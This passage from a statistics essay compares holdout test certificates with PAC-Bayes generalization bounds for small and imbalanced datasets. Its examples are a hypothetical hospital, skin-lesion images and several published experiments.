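Atbir and colleagues trained networks on 19 public datasets, including one of mammography data with a 2% rare class and one on oil spills with 4%. They evaluated the models by F-score, which combines the share of rare cases caught with the share of alarms that are real. In 68 of 76 comparisons, the model with the best F-score did not have the tightest bound. The tightest bounds always came from the setting closest to the ordinary class proportions, so a hospital that chose its model by the bound would tend to pick one that gives too little weight to sick patients.

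Two details of their set-up matter for small data. They trained the posterior for ten passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, too low to move it meaningfully from the prior, so their certificates in effect test models trained on the other half of the training data. They also picked the best prior from 60 candidates by its results on the bound set, and correctly accounted for this by adding ln 60, or 4.1, to the numerator. That addition is trivial with thousands of patients, but with ten cases it would exceed the hospital's whole allowance of 2.6 before any training.

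The hospital could keep all 20 sick patients in the bound set by taking its prior from a model pretrained elsewhere. The limit on the KL term, above which a four-case holdout set would give a tighter bound, rises to 9.8, but the model then has to learn everything specific to the hospital within that limit.

### The skin-lesion data

The images that Sicilia and colleagues used are a real example of a dataset with a few thousand cases of one class and a few dozen of another. ISIC's *Challenge 2018* lists 10,015 training images, and the counts for the seven types of lesion add up to that total. Their baseline reserved 9% of the images for a Hoeffding bound, while their PAC-Bayes method used 45% as its bound set. On average, random splits of those sizes give the following numbers. The certificates are binomial tail bounds for a model that makes no mistakes on the holdout images, with δ = 0.05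 shared equally among the seven types:

| Lesion type | Images | In the holdout set | Certificate, no mistakes | In the bound set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 6,705 | 603 | 0.8% | 3,017 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 100 | 4.8% | 501 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 99 | 4.9% | 495 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 46 | 10.2% | 231 |
| Actinic keratosis and early carcinoma | 327 | 29 | 15.7% | 147 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 13 | 31.6% | 64 |
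| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 10 | 39.0% | 52 |

The rare-disease argument is stronger here than at the hospital. The bound set has five times as many dermatofibromas as the holdout set, so the PAC-Bayes certificate for that class is lower as long as the KL term is below about 18. But a rarer class is not necessarily more important. Dermatofibromas are benign, and a doctor would worry more about the 10.2% for basal cell carcinoma, which is a cancer and the fourth most common type.

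The true certificates are weaker than these because the 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions, and a random split by image can put photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets. If dermatofibromas have the average number of photographs per lesion, their 115 images show about 86 lesions, and the holdout set contains about 8 of them. ISIC's listing gives no patient identifiers, so a researcher can't group the images by patient.

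### Pooled cases and enriched test sets

The rare-class bound depends on having enough sick patients, so a hospital can build an enriched test set with far more of them than a random sample would contain. This works because the distribution of measurements among the sick stays the same when the prevalence changes, a fact that Xia and Klusowski's framework also relies on. With 59 sick and 59 healthy patients and no mistakes, both error rates are at most 6.1% at a joint δ of 0.05. A random sample would need about 2,950 patients, rather than 118, to include as many sick ones.

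The sick patients in the set must resemble the ones the model will see. Cases from a specialist clinic are often more advanced and easier to spot, and a model that catches all of them may miss the early cases that a screening programme is meant to find. An enriched set also doesn't directly measure what share of alarms will be real in use, because that share depends on prevalence. If a model catches 95% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half of the test patients are sick, but only about 28% are correct at 2% prevalence.

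Other hospitals are the natural source of extra cases. Suppose three hospitals each contribute 20 sick patients to a test set, and the model misses none of the 60. The chance of catching all 60 is the product of the chances of catching each one. For a given average miss rate, differences between hospitals can only lower that product, so the usual formula still holds for the average, which is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence.

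The average miss rate can be low even when one hospital's is high, just as the overall error can be low even when the error on a rare class is high. The 20 cases from one hospital show only that its miss rate is at most 13.9%, and certifying a rate of at most 5% at every hospital would take 59 cases from each. Tong and colleagues list the same limitation for their threshold method, which requires the cases within a class to be independent and to come from one source.

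For the hospital with 20 sick patients, a partner hospital with 20 more would help more than any choice of split or bound. The first hospital could train on all of its own cases and test on the partner's. If the model missed none of them, its certified maximum miss rate would be 13.9%, compared with 53% from the hospital's own holdout set. That certificate covers the partner's patients, so the hospital also has to assume that its own sick patients are similar.

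## Which certificate is tighter on small data

The hospital can certify its model's overall error with a holdout set, or it can train on all 1,000 patients and compute a PAC-Bayes bound. Published comparisons differ on which certificate is lower, mainly because the researchers held out different shares of the data and used different holdout bounds. The PAC-Bayes certificate has been lower when the holdout set was tiny. When researchers held out enough examples and used a tight bound, the holdout certificate was usually lower, although its model was sometimes less accurate.

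### A near tie on skin lesions

Sicilia and colleagues compared the two on the ISIC 2018 skin images. They set aside 10% of the images for a final check, which neither method could use. That left about 2,300 images for outlining lesions and about 9,000 for classifying them by type. The baseline networks trained on 90% of the remaining images and got a Hoeffding certificate from the other 10%, at δ = 0.05. The PAC-Bayes networks trained on all of the remaining images, half of which formed the bound set.

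The two kinds of certificate were comparable, as was performance on the final check images, with Hoeffding's bound slightly ahead on both. Training the PAC-Bayes networks on more images therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy.

The researchers could have made both certificates tighter. The classification holdout set had about 900 images, so the two-sided Hoeffding formula they used adds 4.5 points to the measured error. The binomial tail bound would add only 2.3 points if the network were wrong on 20% of the images. For the PAC-Bayes certificate, they estimated the posterior's average error from 1,000 randomly drawn networks, which adds about 3.6 points at the same error rate. The 150,000 draws that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used would reduce this to about 0.3 points. The formula that Sicilia and colleagues give uses δ = 0.05 for both the sampling step and the PAC-Bayes step, so its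 overall guarantee is slightly weaker than 95%.

The certificates also depended on the width of the prior. For the large outlining network, performance was stable up to a standard deviation of 0.03 and dropped suddenly at 0.04. For the other two networks, it got steadily worse as the prior widened.

### Artificial tasks with 30 points

Foong and colleagues asked how low each certificate could go if the training method were designed for it. They generated artificial two-class tasks in which each point was a single number between −2 and 2. A point's class depended on whether a random smooth curve was above or below zero there. Each task had 30 labelled points, or 60 in a separate run.

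They then trained a neural network on 80,000 such tasks to act as the training method, taking a small dataset and returning a classifier or, for PAC-Bayes, a prior and a posterior. They tuned a separate version to minimise each PAC-Bayes certificate and another to minimise the error on held-out points, and compared them all on 1,024 new tasks at δ = 0.1. They also varied the share of points used for the training set or the prior from 0 to 80%, without correcting for the choice of share.

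The best PAC-Bayes certificates, which used 40% of the points for the prior, were slightly lower than any Chernoff holdout certificate. The binomial tail bound gave the lowest certificate in the experiment, with 12 of the 30 points used for training and 18 for testing.

The choice of bound matters a lot with only 18 points. The following table gives certificates for that sample size at δ = 0.1, assuming for the PAC-Bayes bounds that the posterior equals the prior. One of these, the Catoni bound, has a parameter β that the researcher must fix before seeing the data; here β = 2.

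| Mistakes in 18 | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Catoni | PAC-Bayes-kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 43.2% |

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is much looser than the others because of its extra ln(2√n) term, and it was the loosest PAC-Bayes bound in the experiment. For 18 points that term is 2.1, almost as large as the 2.3 for ln(1/δ). The Catoni bound has no such term, but it can do badly when the KL term varies a lot between datasets, because no single β suits them all. Foong and colleagues worked out an example with 30 points, an observed error of 50% and a KL term equally likely to be 1 or 100. The best Catoni bound averaged 94%, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound averaged 84%.

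The model with the lowest certificate had roughly double the true error of the PAC-Bayes model with the same split, which had learned from all 30 points. A hospital that wanted accurate diagnoses would choose the PAC-Bayes model here, even though its certificate was slightly higher. The clinic with 1,000 patients faced the same choice when the split with the lowest certificate gave it a worse model.

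The experiment is a fair test of the bounds but a weak guide to practice. Few researchers have 80,000 similar tasks for tuning a training method, and the tasks had only one measurement per example. Foong and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to realistic data.

### Why PAC-Bayes bounds stop at the Chernoff bound

The binomial tail bound's win follows partly from a theorem in the same paper. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of one generic theorem. A researcher chooses a convex function Δ(q, p) that measures the gap between an observed error q and a true error p. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q then satisfies

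Δ(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ)) / n,

where I depends on Δ and n. It is the largest value that the average of exp(n·Δ) can take, over all possible true errors, when the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. Choosing Δ = kl gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, for which I is at most 2√n. Catoni's choice of Δ gives I = 1.

It might seem that a steeper Δ would give a tighter certificate, since a small gap between q and p would then use up the whole right-hand side. But a steeper Δ also makes I larger. Foong and colleagues prove that the gain can never exceed this cost. Any convex Δ is the upper envelope of a family of linear functions, and the average of the exponential of a linear function is the quantity that appears in the proof of the Chernoff bound. Working through the algebra gives

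Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q‖p) + ln(I)/n

for every allowed Δ. The term ln(I)/n then cancels, so no choice of Δ can give a certificate below the largest p for which

kl(R̂(Q)‖p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If the posterior equals the prior, the KL term is zero and this limit is exactly the Chernoff holdout bound. The binomial tail bound is lower than the Chernoff bound whenever the classifier makes at least one mistake, so no choice of Δ can turn the generic theorem into the binomial tail bound. The generic proof, like Chernoff's, uses the average of an exponential and Markov's inequality, which gives a slightly looser bound than adding up the binomial probabilities exactly.

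The theorem still allows a PAC-Bayes certificate to be lower than a binomial one, because a posterior that learns from the bound set may make fewer mistakes than any model trained on the rest of the data. But the improvement has to outweigh the combined effect of the KL term and the gap between the Chernoff and binomial bounds.

### Two open problems

Foong and colleagues left two questions open. The first is whether some Δ always reaches the limit in their theorem. If so, researchers can drop the ln(2√n) term from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The second is whether a different kind of PAC-Bayes bound could reduce to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior.

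Their own evidence on the ln(2√n) term is mixed. They trained small neural networks to represent Δ, and the certificate came very close to the limit in some simple cases, but training was unstable in two more complicated ones. They list several technical explanations, and also the possibility that no such Δ exists.

In *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, Hellström and Guedj (2023) stress that the bound without the term has not been proved valid, because the best β depends on the data. They show that the term is unnecessary for a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over datasets rather than for at least 95% of them. They also explain that kl is the natural choice of Δ when the loss lies between 0 and 1 because it describes how quickly the probability of a misleading average falls as the sample grows.

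*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* removes the term in the special case where the prior gives equal weight to every model on a finite list and the certificate covers a single model. With 50 models, 100 examples and δ = 0.025, this lowers the slack from 23.0 points to 19.5. But the result is the already known Occam bound, and it doesn't help a hospital that uses a neural network with a continuous prior.

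*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) splits a model's error into the error of a reference classifier and the difference between the two errors. It applies the binomial tail bound to the reference classifier's error, but the difference still requires a PAC-Bayes bound with its own slack, so the total doesn't reduce to a plain binomial certificate.

### Fewer than 100 real records

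Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on real data. They took four public datasets, Bioresponse (3,751 records), Spambase (4,601), Har (10,299) and Mammography (11,183), and made smaller versions by randomly deleting up to 98% of the records. On each version, they trained an ordinary neural network on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%. They also trained a randomised network of the same design on all the records, with a PAC-Bayes bound as the training objective. Both certificates had a failure probability of 0.035, and the results were averaged over five runs.

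Holdout and PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive on the larger versions of the datasets. A difference appeared once Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had deleted at least 75% of the records, and it was largest at 98%, when Spambase had 92 records left and Bioresponse 75. At that size, the holdout certificates were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse. The researchers conclude that self-certified learning works on small data. Har and Mammography showed no such gap, perhaps because each still had more than 200 records.

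### Why the two experiments disagree

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Foong and colleagues to the data and the training methods. They used real datasets and trained each network by minimising a bound, whereas the earlier experiment used artificial tasks and a training method tuned on 80,000 similar ones. These differences probably matter, because a method tuned that way can learn a new task from 12 points, so it loses little when 18 points go into the test set. An untrained network would lose much more.

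However, the size of the holdout set explains much of the result. In the artificial tasks, the best holdout certificate came from testing on 60% of the points. The real-data experiment always held out 10%, which was about nine of the 92 Spambase records. Even if the network got all nine right, its certificate would be 31%. The PAC-Bayes certificate could use a bound set of up to half the records. The next table gives the lowest possible certificates, for a model that makes no mistakes, at the experiment's failure probabilities. The PAC-Bayes column again assumes a KL term of zero.

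| Records used for the certificate | Share of the 92 | Binomial tail holdout bound | PAC-Bayes-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| 18 | 20% | 17.0% | 27.7% |
| 46 | 50% | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| 55 | 60% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

The holdout bound is lower in every row. The experiment compared the first entry in the holdout column with the lower entries in the PAC-Bayes column. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results when holding out 20%, but that still leaves only 18 test records.

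They also kept the best of several splits for PAC-Bayes, but not for the holdout networks. Correcting for four candidate splits would raise the lowest possible PAC-Bayes certificate with 46 records from 12.8% to 15.4%. The correction would not have changed the ranking on Spambase, but it is much larger than it would be on a full-size dataset.

The holdout share can't explain the whole gap, though. With nine test emails, a certificate between 70% and 80% corresponds to three or four mistakes, so the ordinary networks misclassified at least a third of them. A PAC-Bayes certificate below 20% with 46 emails in the bound set requires an observed error below 3%, however little the posterior moved. The two networks had the same design, and the ordinary one trained on only nine fewer emails, which seems unlikely to have made so much difference. The test results may reflect bad luck, since five runs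 with nine test emails each give only 45 results, or the ordinary training may have worked badly on so few emails.

Whatever the cause, a plain holdout test could have benefited from the same good fortune. A certificate below 20% with those 46 emails required a KL term below about 4, even if the posterior made no mistakes. With such a narrow prior, that allows only a tiny movement of the coefficients, so the prior must already have classified nearly all of the emails correctly. If its central network had made one mistake on them, the binomial tail bound would have certified its error rate as at most about 11%.

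### Testing the prior instead

This suggests a fairer comparison, in which both methods train a model on the same first part of the data. The holdout method then tests that model on the rest, while the PAC-Bayes method trains a posterior and computes a bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues made this comparison for 14 published results by Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, including full-size versions of the same four datasets. In 13 of the 14, the holdout certificate for the prior's central network was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call the PAC-Bayes approach in such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

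They also help explain this pattern by proving that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best certificate any posterior can reach depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over models with different observed errors. The type of model and the source of the data matter only through that distribution. If a narrow prior puts nearly all its weight on networks with about the same error, moving from the prior to a posterior can't improve the certificate much.

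PAC-Bayes can still give the tighter certificate in principle. In an example from Picard-Weibel and colleagues, the prior gives equal weight to two models. On 500 examples, one makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half of the time. The prior's average observed error is 25%, so no holdout test of the prior can certify an error below that. The PAC-Bayes certificate for a posterior that favours the model with no mistakes is 6.2% at δ = 0.05. But a researcher could test both models on the 500 examples, allow each a failure probability of 0.025, and get a binomial certificate of 0.7% for the model with no mistakes. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are too many models to list.

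Suppose the hospital trains on 500 of its 1,000 patients and the model is wrong about 50 of the rest. The binomial tail bound certifies that model at 12.5%. If the hospital then trains a posterior on all 1,000 patients and the KL term reaches 5, the posterior's observed error on the second 500 must fall from 10% to about 6.0% for its PAC-Bayes-kl certificate to be as low. If researchers could drop the ln(2√n) term, 7.0% would be enough. A posterior that has learned a lot from the second half might improve that much, but one that has barely moved from its prior will not.

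Foong and colleagues note that Langford had also found, in earlier work, that holdout bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples.

### Varying the size of the holdout set

In a more recent experiment, Lamb and colleagues varied the holdout share, which the other experiments mostly kept fixed or tuned separately. They tested, on four benchmarks, language models that screen text for safety problems. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, computed a Chernoff certificate from the held-out part, and compared it with a PAC-Bayes certificate for a model adapted on the full training set.

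With very small holdout shares, PAC-Bayes gave the tighter certificate on all four benchmarks, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The holdout certificate became tighter than PAC-Bayes at a holdout share of about 10% on these two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two certificates stayed within 3 points of each other throughout. PAC-Bayes helped most on the smaller benchmarks, where a holdout set must take up a substantial share of the data to give a competitive certificate.

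This fits both earlier experiments. Researchers should expect a PAC-Bayes bound to be tighter than a holdout bound when they hold out very little data, and looser when they hold out a large share. The exact crossover points may not apply to hospital records, because these models had already learned a great deal from other text before they saw the benchmarks. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, using the binomial tail bound instead of the Chernoff bound would also move the crossover to a smaller holdout share.

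Pretraining could also help PAC-Bayes, because a pretrained model can supply a good prior without using any of the hospital's own data. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) pursues certificates of this kind for models that learn from only a few examples. With a pretrained prior, all 1,000 of the hospital's patients could go into the bound set. If the KL term were zero, the slack in the square-root form would then be 6.0 points, compared with 8.2 for a bound set of 500. The hospital could also test the pretrained model directly on its 1,000 patients, so the PAC-Bayes bound is worth computing only if further training improves the model enough to outweigh the slack the KL term adds.

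### What the comparisons leave out

None of these three experiments compared certificates for a rare class, although the skin-lesion data and Mammography are both imbalanced. In Mammography, about 2% of the records belong to the rare class. Foong and colleagues discarded tasks with unequal classes, so that a classifier that always gave the same answer would be wrong about half the time.

The smallest version of Mammography had 224 records, of which about five would be rare cases. The 10% holdout set would contain one rare case or none. If it contained one and the model classified it correctly, the binomial certificate for the rare-class error at δ = 0.05 would be 95%. If all five were in a PAC-Bayes bound set, and the posterior equalled the prior and classified all five correctly, the certificate would be 59%. A holdout test of a finished model on the same five cases, also with no errors,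 would give 45%, but the model would have had no rare cases to learn from.
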